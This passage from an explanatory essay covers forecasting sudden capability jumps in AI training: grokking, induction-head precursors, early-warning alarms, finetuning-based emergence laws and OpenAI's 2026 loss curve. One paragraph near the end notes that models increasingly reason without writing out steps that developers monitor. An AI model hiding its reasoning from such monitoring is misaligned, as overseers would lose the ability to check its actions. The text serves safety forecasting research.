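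If chance determines whether a run gains the ability, no measurement made before training can show for certain whether a particular run will succeed. A forecaster can still estimate the share of runs that succeed at each size and how well the successful runs perform, then extend both trends. This takes many runs. At a size where half of them succeed, the standard error of the estimated share is about 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 with 100. The result is a probabilistic forecast, such as a 70% chance that the next model will have the ability.

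That method also fails below the minimum capacity. If all 200 runs at one size fail, the chance of success at that size is probably below 1.5%, by the same calculation used for twenty releases without a jump. That bound doesn't apply to the next size up, where successful runs may suddenly appear.

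## Warning signs inside a training run

An ability can appear abruptly within a single training run after a long period of flat scores. In small networks, researchers have found internal measurements that were already changing during those flat periods. Most of this work concerns grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples learns the general rule much later, and the formation of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns.

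### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the examples. Within 1,000 training steps it got almost all of those examples right. On the other half, its accuracy improved little until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

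At step 50,000, nobody could have told from these two scores whether the network would ever learn the rule. On another operation that Power and colleagues tried, networks never learned the rule in the time allowed. The timing also depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the training examples covered 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% increased the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%.

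In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They traced the delay before the network generalizes to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the network's weights. So the length of the delay depends partly on how researchers set up the training.

### Progress behind a flat score

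Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. It does this at five speeds of rotation, or frequencies, and scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b roughly as

score(c) = Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

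where wₖ is the k-th frequency. Every term reaches its maximum at the correct answer, so the five waves reinforce one another there and mostly cancel elsewhere.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could check how much of it the network had already learned at earlier points in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured its loss on the training examples. This raises the loss only a little if the network relies on memorised answers, but a lot if it relies on rotation. They also kept only the five frequencies to see how well rotation worked by itself.

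| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Ordinary scores | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises the examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | The rotation method gradually forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | The memorised answers fade away |

The memorised answers faded because the training method penalised large weights, and rotation needed smaller weights than memorisation did. By the time the test score jumped, the network had already built most of the ability.

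These progress measures explain a jump but can't forecast one, because Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied a harder puzzle in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). A network receives a string of, say, 50 binary digits and must predict whether three particular digits include an odd or even number of ones. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a prediction based on only two of the right digits is no more accurate than a coin toss. The network's accuracy stays at 50% for a long time and then rises quickly to 100%.

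The network does not seem to search at random until it gets lucky. If it did, its chance of success would be the same at every step. A run that had failed for 10,000 steps would be no closer to success than one that had just started, and nothing inside it could serve as a warning. Some runs would also succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues found none that did in a million trials. The time a run took depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on the order of the data.

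In simplified cases, each training step provably pushes the weights for the three relevant digits slightly harder than the other weights. The largest change in any weight since the start of training therefore grows while accuracy is still flat. This measure also looked different for a network trained on random answers, which is a small but useful check against false alarms.

### Why an induction head needs a previous-token head

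Induction heads matter more for forecasting because they form in ordinary language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates their effect with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Once the heads have formed, a model is better at completing the name "Dursley" when it comes up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

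An attention head is a component that lets a model use information from earlier in the text. Each earlier token has a "key", which works like a label, and the current token has a "query", which works like a search request. The head copies information from the tokens whose keys match the query. Suppose that the text has contained "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs":

1. To continue the pattern, the model has to find "Dursley", the word that came after the earlier "Mrs".
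2. In the first layer, the key for "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. A search for "Mrs" would find the earlier "Mrs" instead.
3. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. "Dursley" now carries a record that "Mrs" came before it.
4. A head in the second layer can then search for tokens that came after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word. This second head is the induction head.

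The induction head can't work until the previous-token head does, which makes the previous-token head a candidate precursor. This dependence also explains why one-layer models never develop induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the design so that each key could include information from the previous token. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual. So a precursor can depend on the model's design, and a developer watching for previous-token heads in these altered models could have missed the jump.

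Other experiments support the sequence. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that cutting the direct link between the first-layer heads and the model's output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so those heads matter because of what they pass to the second layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model in which only three of 19 measured quantities make up the induction head, and one of those three directs attention to the preceding item.

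In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models was 1–2% of the way through training. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve, which is unusual for a single ability.

### Candidate signals

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, can estimate when induction heads will form before training has even begun. They use the batch size B, which is the number of text sequences in each training update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. Their formula for the number of updates U is

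ln U = 13.26 − 0.37 ln B − 0.62 ln C

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23%, but each update uses twice as much text, so the model needs 55% more tokens.

The correlation between predicted and observed timing was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The formula was derived from these same models, so the correlation doesn't show how well it predicts timing in new ones. Aoyama and colleagues did get similar results when they trained two more seeds for each of six settings. They found no significant effect of model size, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tended to jump earlier.

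Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether induction heads form at all, by training 60 models on text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared.

A formula like this is useful for planning, but it gives the same answer for every seed. The other candidate signals use measurements from the run itself.

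Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for oscillations in the training loss. They trained networks on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and penalty on large weights. Networks whose loss oscillated strongly in the first 400 steps tended to have learned the rule by step 10,000. The signal indicates whether grokking will happen but not when. It can also give false alarms, because high learning rates can cause oscillations without grokking.

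Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the "local learning coefficient", which measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights. If the coefficient is λ, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current one is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. Halving ε therefore cuts the volume about a thousandfold if λ is 10 and about a millionfold if λ is 20.

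In a language model with 3 million parameters, plateaus in this coefficient divided training into five stages. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, the order that the mechanism requires. But Hoogland and colleagues found the plateaus by smoothing the completed curve. They have shown how to divide a finished run into stages, which is much easier than giving a warning during one.

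Spectral indicators measure how a network's activity or weight changes are spread across directions. Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026) derived several of them and studied four kinds of abrupt transition. According to Howe, they found signs of precursors but reported no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler methods. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a shift in one spectral measure coincides with a plateau in the loss, so it may give little warning beyond the loss curve itself.

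Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found that one spectral signal came before grokking on modular arithmetic and a bracket-counting task, but after it on one that involved following written commands. A different signal came before grokking on all three tasks. To calculate it, Xu updates the network on one batch of examples and then another, repeats this from the same starting point with the batches in the opposite order, and compares the results. A large difference means the loss surface is strongly curved.

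Xu had chosen the alarm threshold in earlier work on arithmetic, so the two newer tasks were a partial test in advance. The alarm came before grokking in all but one or two of the 27 runs that grokked. But the timing of the alarm is a poor guide to the timing of the event, as three bracket-counting runs with identical settings and different seeds show:

| Alarm at step | Grokking at step | Lead time |
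|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 | 15,500 |

The run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok. Xu finds that lead time grows steadily with grokking time, but lead time is grokking time minus alarm time, so this is nearly guaranteed when most alarms come near the start of training.

Very little is known about how often the signal gives false alarms, because only two of the 29 runs on the newer tasks failed to grok. In earlier arithmetic runs that never grokked, the curvature still rose 30- to 50-fold. An alarm requires only a tenfold rise, though the signal must also exceed a fixed minimum. Xu has better evidence that the signal is involved in grokking. Suppressing the effect delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, and amplifying it could speed up grokking on two of them.

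### Howe's forecasts

Howe wrote forecasting rules in advance and scored them on new runs. The main experiment used 30 two-layer networks with identical settings and different seeds. The networks learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before, and some passages repeated earlier ones at varying distances. The event to forecast was a network reaching a fixed level of success at continuing repeated text. The alarm went off when a first-layer attention head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

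All 30 networks gained the ability, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rank correlation between alarm time and event time was 0.977, where 1 would mean the alarms came in the same order as the events. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the steps before the event. The loss-based rule described earlier matched that correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its best-performing threshold in hindsight. In the worst case, it raised the alarm 25 steps after the event.

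The networks were already getting slightly better at copying before the jump, but this gradual improvement had almost no relation to when the jump came (rank correlation −0.03). A more sensitive test of the ability, which can reveal hidden progress in other cases, would therefore not have helped predict the timing of this jump.

Howe then used 15 of the seeds to set a window of 300 steps after each alarm within which the event should occur. The events in the other 15 runs all fell inside their windows. Without the alarm, a forecaster would have needed a window of about 1,750 steps to cover all 30 events. Three further tests used settings that Howe had not tried before:

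| Test | Forecast | Events inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds, same settings | 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | 15/15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | Same as above | 10/10 |
| A different artificial language | Same as above | 9/10 |
| New learning rate | 1.11–1.36 times the alarm step | 5/5 |

The first test was not blind, but Howe fixed the rules for the other three before training the networks.

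To measure false alarms, Howe built runs in which the ability could not form. Some used text without repetition, so training did not reward copying. Others used networks with only one layer. None of the 15 blocked runs in the main experiment raised an alarm.

Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even in the text without repetition, but they didn't. In that language, the current token alone was enough to predict the next one, so information about the previous token was useful only for copying.

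### Where the forecasts failed

The language that produced ten false alarms in ten blocked runs was deliberately designed to remove this lucky feature. Each token depended partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head was useful even to a network that could never learn to copy. Howe had predicted the false alarms. The absence of a necessary part can therefore be a reliable sign that no jump is imminent, but its presence is a good warning only if the part has no other use in the network.

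Howe solved this by raising the alarm only when the network had a previous-token head and was also beginning to improve at copying. Howe had fixed this combined rule in advance too, and it gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability formed, the rule put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The fixed window was also unreliable when training settings changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event, and based the last forecast in the table on this ratio.

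The new rule works across more settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is more than four times as wide as the original window and nearly as wide as the full spread of event times in the main experiment. The rule therefore helps estimate roughly when the ability will appear under new settings, but it adds little when a forecaster already has results from other seeds. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84%.

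Howe's earlier attempt to forecast grokking was less successful. It used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, including some with changes to the training that shifted the timing of grokking by up to a factor of about 100. On unaltered digit runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms from runs that had learned the wrong structure. It failed on altered runs because it relied partly on the size of the weights to avoid false alarms, and the alterations changed that size.

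Alarm thresholds fitted to either digits or arithmetic did not work on the other. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate down to 5%, because some networks that never learned the rule showed more internal progress than successful networks did before their jumps.

The most impressive signal, a spectral measure that had given 34,200 steps of warning in validation, also failed. It raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Similarly, a step in GPS processing at midnight had looked like slow slip before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

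### How strong is the evidence?

Howe's combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. By the calculation used earlier for twenty releases without a jump, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as nearly 9%. The trap language is the harder test, but it had only ten blocked runs, so the rate there could be as high as 26%. If only one run in 100 contained a jump, a false-alarm rate of 9% would make about nine in ten alarms false.

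The forecast windows have a similar problem. Even if the windows captured only 60% of events, five hits out of five would happen about 8% of the time. The combined result of 39 hits out of 40 is more convincing, but it comes from related experiments on one ability in small networks.

A single author, Howe, also made all the forecasts, designed the languages, chose the rules and scored the results. Howe published timestamped plans before collecting the data and reported many failed predictions, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the plans are in Howe's own public repository, and no outside body registered them.

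Other researchers' work supports the order of events more strongly than the forecasts. Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads form before induction heads in a model trained on ordinary text. Howe found the same order in seven sets of public models from three families, but the models' snapshots are too far apart to measure lead times well. In OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens, but the copying ability was not. The ability was present by 21 billion tokens, so the lead could have been anything up to 20 billion tokens.

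Someone else could run a partial test on the Pythia models, which have ten seeds per size. But Howe found that in some Pythia models the precursor appeared only about one snapshot before the jump, so new runs with more frequent measurements would be better. Howe did all the experiments on one graphics card, so a full replication would take little compute.

### What would change in a frontier run

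AI researchers have several advantages over seismologists. They can repeat a run, build others in which the event cannot happen, and change a suspected cause to see whether the timing shifts. They can also read every weight in a network at every step, while seismologists have to infer what is happening on a fault through kilometres of rock. Ten short runs with Howe's trap language revealed the kind of false alarm that earthquake researchers failed to count for decades.

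Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, hopes developers will use these advantages to watch for precursors of unsafe abilities and intervene during training. A developer training a frontier model lacks some of these advantages. It can read the weights, but it usually has only one full-scale run, with no other seeds to calibrate an alarm and no blocked runs to test it.

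Howe recommends that developers build a library of blocked runs by removing the training material that an ability needs, such as repetition for copying. It is much less clear what a developer would remove to prevent a model from learning to find software vulnerabilities or deceive its users, or whether the rest of the model would still be comparable. Blocked runs would be practical with small models, but the developer would need evidence that the alarm works at full scale, and Howe's thresholds did not transfer even between digits and arithmetic.

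The lead time may also be short. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the alarm always comes 84% of the way to the event. The developer would get more than nine days of warning for an ability that appears on day 60, but only about four to eight hours for induction heads, which form 1–2% of the way through a large run. Nobody knows whether the 84% figure holds for other abilities or for large models.

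Identifying the precursor is the hardest part. Researchers knew to look for previous-token heads only because they had already analyzed trained models and worked out how induction heads function. For most of the abilities that worry developers, no one knows in comparable detail which components are involved or in what order they form.

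## Predicting a jump from weaker models and training loss

A developer that doesn't know how an ability works inside a network can still look for clues in how weaker models behave, but sometimes there don't seem to be any. Suppose every existing model scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, the same as guessing. The developer is about to train a model with ten times as much compute and wants to know whether it will score 25% again or 70%.

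*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem emergence prediction. It is much harder than forecasting a score that has already begun to rise. Weaker models' scores are flat before the jump, so researchers have looked for other information in these models: successes too rare for an ordinary test to record, patterns in the answers to individual questions, results after extra training, and pretraining loss.

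### Counting rare successes

A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one that never succeeds both score zero on an ordinary test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such models by letting a model keep trying until it succeeds a set number of times. If it needs K attempts to succeed r times, its success rate is about r/K. This estimate's relative error is about 1/√r, so ten successes give the rate to within about 30%, however rare successes are.

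A forecaster can then extend the trend in these rates. The chance of getting every token in an answer right falls exponentially with the loss on those tokens, as in the earlier example of ten-digit answers. If that loss shrinks as a power of model size N, the success rate is

P = exp(−c / N^α)

where c and α come from fitting the formula to small models. Here is an invented example, in which the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts:

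| Relative model size | Success rate | Likely score on 100 problems, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1 or 2 |
| 1,000 | 8% | about 8 |
| 10,000 | 22% | about 22 |

An ordinary test would show no difference between the two smallest models, although one is a hundred times as likely to succeed as the other. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation to predict how well it would write code, and were off by 0.05%.

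The method needs tasks that are quick to attempt and easy to check. Getting ten successes at a rate of one in 100,000 takes about a million attempts. That is practical for a short program that a computer can test, but not for a research project that takes a model a day and needs an expert to judge the result.

Lucky guesses also limit what a weaker model's rare successes can show. A model can guess a three-digit number correctly about once in 1,000 attempts, so a success rate near that level doesn't show whether it can add. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses are so common that rare real successes can't be detected among them.

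Even precise measurements don't guarantee a smooth trend. Hu and colleagues also found abilities whose success rates didn't fit the standard formula. If the rate starts to rise faster in larger models, a forecast based on small ones will be too low.

### Separating easy and hard questions

On multiple-choice tests, a flat average can hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in each test by difficulty and looked at how scores on each group changed with scale. On easy questions, performance rose, dipped and then rose steadily. On hard questions, it fell at first and recovered later. The following invented scores show how the two patterns can produce a jump:

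| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 18% | 34% |
| 5 (largest) | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The average doesn't rise until model 4, but a forecaster who looked at the groups separately would know that the first three models were not just guessing. Wu and Lo fit a separate curve to each group, extend both, and combine them to predict where the average will start to rise.

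The weak point of this method is the choice of curve. Three scores that go up and then down could be the start of a long decline, so the forecaster has to assume that scores will rise again. Wu and Lo had good reason to assume this because they studied tasks on which larger models had already improved, but the same assumption would be a guess for a task that no model can do yet.

### Finetuning weaker models

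Snell and colleagues finetune weak models, giving them extra training on examples of the task. They use the results to predict when a stronger model will be able to do the task without finetuning, given only a few worked examples in its prompt.

They began with OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used snapshots saved during training. They described performance on a task with a bent line known as a ReLU:

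score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score of a model that can't do the task. E is the loss at which the ability appears, which is what a forecaster wants to know. While L is above E, the score stays at B. Once L falls below E, the score rises by A for each unit that L drops.

Finetuned models followed the same flat-then-rising pattern, but the rise began in weaker models, those with higher loss. Finetuning on more examples moved the start of the rise to an even higher loss. At the same pretraining loss, the shift was the same for all three model sizes.

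Snell and colleagues described the shift with what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Nobody can observe E directly, so the researchers substituted this formula into the bent line and fitted all the constants at once to the test scores. They gave more weight to the runs with the fewest finetuning examples, which are closest to the case they wanted to predict. To get the forecast, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

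Suppose, as an invented case, that k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70, with natural logarithms:

| Examples | Loss at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |
| 250 | 1.98 |
| 6 (in the prompt only) | 1.79 |

If the best existing model has a loss of 1.95, the developer can observe the first three rows. The last row is the forecast that a model will need a loss of about 1.79 to do the task without finetuning.

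The forecast is sensitive to the shape of the curve. Setting α = 2 and adjusting the other constants to give the same values at 8,000 and 250 examples changes the value at 1,000 examples by only 0.01, which might be lost in the noise of the finetuning runs. But the forecast moves from 1.79 to 1.88, a change nine times as large.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: MMLU's exam questions, GSM8K's school maths problems, CommonsenseQA's everyday reasoning questions, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They used only models that still scored at or near chance without finetuning. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) of the actual loss, and often much closer. They also calculated a probability distribution for each threshold, so the method can give a probabilistic forecast as well as a single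 number. The distribution peaked near the true value but had a fairly long tail.

In some cases, the method worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute mentioned earlier, a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years

or about ten months. If better training methods also tripled what developers got from each unit of compute every year, it would take only about six months. The 25-fold increase that a two-year wait allows would go well beyond the range that Snell and colleagues tested.

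OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's programming scores covered a thousandfold increase in compute, which would take more than four years at the same rate of growth. But OpenAI was extending a trend in problems that small models could sometimes solve. When the smaller models had no successes, the best demonstrated prediction covered a far smaller increase in compute.

A fourfold reach would still be useful if it were reliable, but there is little evidence that it is. Larger open models had already risen above chance on all four benchmarks, so the study can't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. The law will produce a threshold for any task, including one that requires a lower loss than any model can reach.

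The method also needs training examples and models that can learn from them. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and measured performance on a separate set. For an ability such as proving famous open problems, nobody has thousands of worked examples to train on. For an ability such as writing malicious software, the developer would have to teach weak models the dangerous skill to forecast it. And if the finetuned models also stay at chance, the forecaster has no rise in performance to extrapolate from.

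Snell and colleagues did try something closer to frontier work, a difficult set of programming problems called APPS, as a case study.

### Loss thresholds

The emergence law treats loss as the best measure of how far along a model is. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on the tasks they tested. On some tasks, every model scored at chance until its loss fell below a particular level, and then scores rose. They found the same pattern when they used smooth scores.

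A threshold in loss is more useful than one in parameters because a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more text. A developer watching only for large models would miss such a small model. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenLLaMA, and relied on it when they used snapshots from a single training run instead of training many separate models.

However, Du and colleagues compared models with the same training text, design and method of splitting text into tokens. When any of these differs, two models with the same loss can have quite different abilities.

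If a forecaster knows the threshold, a scaling law can convert it into compute. Using the formula that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, the extra compute needed to go from loss L₁ to loss L₂ is

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₂ − c) / (L₁ − c))^(1/b)

where c is the minimum loss, as before. As an invented example, take a current loss of 2.0, with c = 1.5 and b = −0.05:

| Threshold | Extra compute needed | Time at fivefold growth a year |
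|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 33 times | 2.2 years |
| 1.90 | 87 times | 2.8 years |
| 1.88 | 240 times | 3.4 years |

An error of 0.02 nats in the loss threshold moves the predicted date by more than seven months. Quadrupling the compute would lower the loss by only 0.03 nats here, so an error of 0.1 nats, the largest that Snell and colleagues saw, would make a ten-month forecast worthless. Their method can predict a jump that far ahead only when its errors are much smaller.

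As with thresholds in model size, researchers can find a loss threshold only after some models have crossed it, unless they use a method such as finetuning.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models over four years, giving outsiders their first chance to compare a leading developer's losses with its models' abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from being trained to predict a very large collection of text. Predicting text better is equivalent to compressing it better, because a program can give likely tokens shorter codes.

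The published measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), a Chinese column on the essay, explains perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. By that measure, GPT-3.5 was choosing between about 2.7 options per token, and a model with a loss of 0.76 would be choosing between about 2.1.

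OpenAI calculated these figures on code from its own projects, which it had kept out of the training data. The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Huxiu and another Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家罕见预警！AI预训练大爆发在即，人类必须设立停止点* (2026), give the same values for the four levels at which Pachocki saw new abilities. Huxiu also gives the one level he named in advance.

| Loss | Ability linked to it | When Pachocki made the link |
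|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | The first ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Afterwards |
| About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) | Afterwards |
| Below 0.8 | Breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity | Afterwards |
| About 0.76 | A run of solutions to open mathematics problems | Afterwards |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further major abilities, not specified | In advance |

Only the last row is a forecast. The others are descriptions, and a similar list could be made for almost any steadily falling number. Because OpenAI released its models one after another, everything that improved between 2022 and 2026 would correlate with their abilities, including the amount of later training and the quality of the software around them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nobody on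 Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

The mathematics row has somewhat better support than the others. According to Huxiu, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, so it had a record of failures for comparison. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in the company's internal chat. This looks like a threshold, but it comes from one sequence of models at one company, and those models differed in more than their loss.

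Models have improved more steadily at doing complex reasoning without writing out their steps. Huxiu describes an OpenAI study from the same month that found this ability kept improving as pretraining loss fell. That matters for safety because developers read those steps to monitor what a model is doing. A trend like this is easier to forecast than the sudden run of mathematical results.

The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is hard to test because it doesn't specify an ability, and Huxiu adds that current tests might not detect new abilities. If something impressive happens at 0.69, people will probably count it as a success, and it isn't clear what would count as a failure. Pachocki could make the claim testable by naming a set of problems, the score he expects on them at that level if there is a jump, and the score he would expect without one.

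### When the next level might come

The date of the next level depends on how quickly loss continues to fall. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range would take five to six months at the new rate, but roughly three to four years at the old one.

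So a forecaster has to decide whether the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that progress sped up because OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. It could then apply two years of research at once and use computing power that it had not yet put into pretraining. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-off catch-up, and the rate should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

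Plotting loss against training compute would help test this. If loss fell smoothly with compute, the bend in the curve would come mostly from OpenAI suddenly using more compute. If loss fell faster than the old scaling law predicted, better methods must also have contributed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see that plot, but OpenAI's chart only shows loss by date.

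The forecast is even less certain because the minimum loss is unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's weaknesses. If the scaling exponent is again −0.05 and the minimum loss on OpenAI's code is 0.3, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 16 times as much compute. If the minimum is instead 0.6, it takes about 12,000 times as much. These figures ignore improvements in training methods, but they show why a small reduction in loss could be easy or practically impossible.

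The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the curve's shape also comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts this but notes that the test set is small. Recent models may train on more code, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code more than their other abilities.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, and the model predicts the code equally well overall, a loss of 0.90 per token rises to 1.00. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

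### Gains that don't appear in loss

The chart is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In that period OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They learn to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example, using figures published by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. A forecaster who knew only the loss would have predicted the same score for both.

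Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent research tool and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. His figures show how much can change after that.

The effect is visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If he is right, a forecaster would have done better to ask when each company would adopt the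 method than to watch its models' training loss.

In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching change in the trend of two broad capability indices, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas on many tests a model can write thousands before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

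Forecasts of changes in these indices based on loss would therefore have missed the 2024 acceleration and given a false alarm in 2026. Loss looks like a better predictor of the mathematical breakthroughs, which came while it was falling rapidly. But someone who picks the event after seeing the curve can nearly always find one that fits, as the search for earthquake precursors showed.

### Proxy metrics and fitted predictors

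Loss is a proxy metric, a measurement that stands in for the ability a forecaster cares about. The obvious way to improve a forecast is to choose a better proxy or combine several.

A lower average loss doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. Suppose two models each answer two questions that have two options. One gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 both times, so it gets both right with an average loss of 0.67. The other gives the correct options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.49. Its average loss is much lower, at 0.38, but it gets only one right. Loss and accuracy usually improve together over many questions, but a forecast of a jump often depends on the questions where they don't.

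The choice of text also matters. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures loss separately on many kinds of writing, because a good result on one kind may not carry over to another. OpenAI's chart covers only its own code, so it may be a better guide to programming than to, say, medical advice.

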